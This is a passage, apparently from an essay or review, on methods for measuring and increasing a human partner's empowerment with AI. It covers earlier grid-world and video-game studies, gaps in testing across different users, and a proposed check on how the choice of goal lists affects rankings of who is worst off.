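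Ellis and colleagues describe two earlier methods for empowering a human partner. Du and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment by simulating random actions, and Myers and colleagues (2024) learned an approximation of it. Both groups worked mainly with simple grids and video games.

None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they could do more at the end than at the beginning. None compared users who differed in literacy, disability or legal status, although the main attraction of Heitzig and Potham's measure is that it can take such differences into account. Researchers also do not yet know how much the goal-counting problem matters in practice. They could ask several groups with different religions and occupations to draw up lists of goals, score the same thousand users on each list, and see how often the users who rank as worst off differ from list to list. If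 they rarely differed, a developer could use the measure to decide whom to help first without settling whose list is right.
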